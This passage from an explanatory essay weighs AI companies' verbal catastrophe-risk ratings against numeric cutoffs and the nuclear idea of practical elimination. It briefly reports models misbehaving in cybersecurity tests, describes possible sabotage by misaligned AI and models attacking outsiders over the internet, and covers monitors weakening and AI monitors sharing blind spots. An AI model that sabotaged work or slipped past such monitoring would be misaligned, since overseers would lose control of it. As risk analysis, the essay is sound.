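| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 18 months | 60% |

Even the lowest figure is about 50 times the cutoff. These figures are opinions and could all be too high, but a company has to be almost certain of that to screen out AI catastrophe. Someone who gave the researchers' median a 1 percent chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no risk, would still estimate the risk at about 5 in a million a year.

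The forecasts are less useful for deciding whether a single scenario falls below a cutoff. They combine every way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and a novice with a known pathogen may account for very little of that risk. However, an attack that kills thousands is far less severe than extinction and could be much more likely. The forecasts are a strong reason not to dismiss AI catastrophe as a whole, but they do not provide the missing numbers for the weapons scenario.

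### What a rating of "very low" claims

AI companies rate the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risks from known chemical and biological weapons and from sabotage by its own AI as "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". By catastrophic risk it meant the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

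None of these ratings corresponds to a stated probability. The sabotage rating is especially hard to interpret because the harm is itself an increase in risk. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance starts at 5 percent, raising it by half adds 2.5 percentage points. If "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of such sabotage, the added risk of catastrophe is 25 in a million. If it means one in a million, the added risk is a thousand times smaller.

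Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned AI into smaller claims, but these are verbal too. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and "unlikely" that they have strong covert capabilities. If there were such misalignment, it thinks that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a reader takes these phrases to mean 2 percent, 10 percent and 60 percent, and a catastrophe requires all three things to go wrong:

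2% × 10% × 40% = 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250

A probability of 0.08% is 800 times one in a million, but many people would still call it very low. The individual claims are useful because critics can dispute each of them, but they don't show that the total probability is below any particular cutoff.

The company also changed two ratings in August. It raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that uncertainty, rather than new evidence, led to the change. The change is reasonable because greater uncertainty can raise the mean of a risk estimate even if the median stays the same. But an outsider cannot tell how much of a rating reflects the estimated risk and how much reflects doubt about the estimate.

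The second change corrected the February assessment. Anthropic now thinks the weapons risk at that time was "low", because the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The filters had been off on those platforms since May 2025. Nuclear engineers would call the possibility of such omissions completeness uncertainty. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other problems remain unknown.

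Outside reviewers can catch some mistakes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" based on the report's evidence alone, although more evidence had appeared since. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence, so two careful readers could describe the same material differently.

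### Would practical elimination work better?

Practical elimination suits AI better in one respect, because a company could not dismiss a disaster just by calculating a low frequency and would have to keep adding practicable safeguards. For the weapons scenario, the company could treat use of a public model, theft of the model and misuse by a contractor as separate sequences, each with its own safeguards.

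Some narrow sequences of events might be almost physically impossible. AISI had deliberately left internet access on for its cybersecurity tests, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. If testers physically disconnect the computers from every outside network, a model cannot attack outsiders over the internet during the test, whatever its abilities or aims. Testers would still have to make sure that nobody reconnected the computers or carried harmful code out.

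The weapons scenario as a whole has no barrier of this kind, because the public has to be able to use the model. The safeguards can also share a weakness that makes them fail together, which nuclear engineers would call a common-cause failure. At Anthropic, a single setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters that block dangerous answers and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

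Monitoring, another possible layer, may be getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Developers also commonly use one AI model to monitor another, and the two may share blind spots.

For AI, it would be as hard to establish "high confidence" that a sequence is extremely unlikely as to establish its probability. Practical elimination would still give a company a reason to find and fix a setting like Anthropic's, even if the estimated risk were already low. But the company can meet the duty to keep adding safeguards only while it controls the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.
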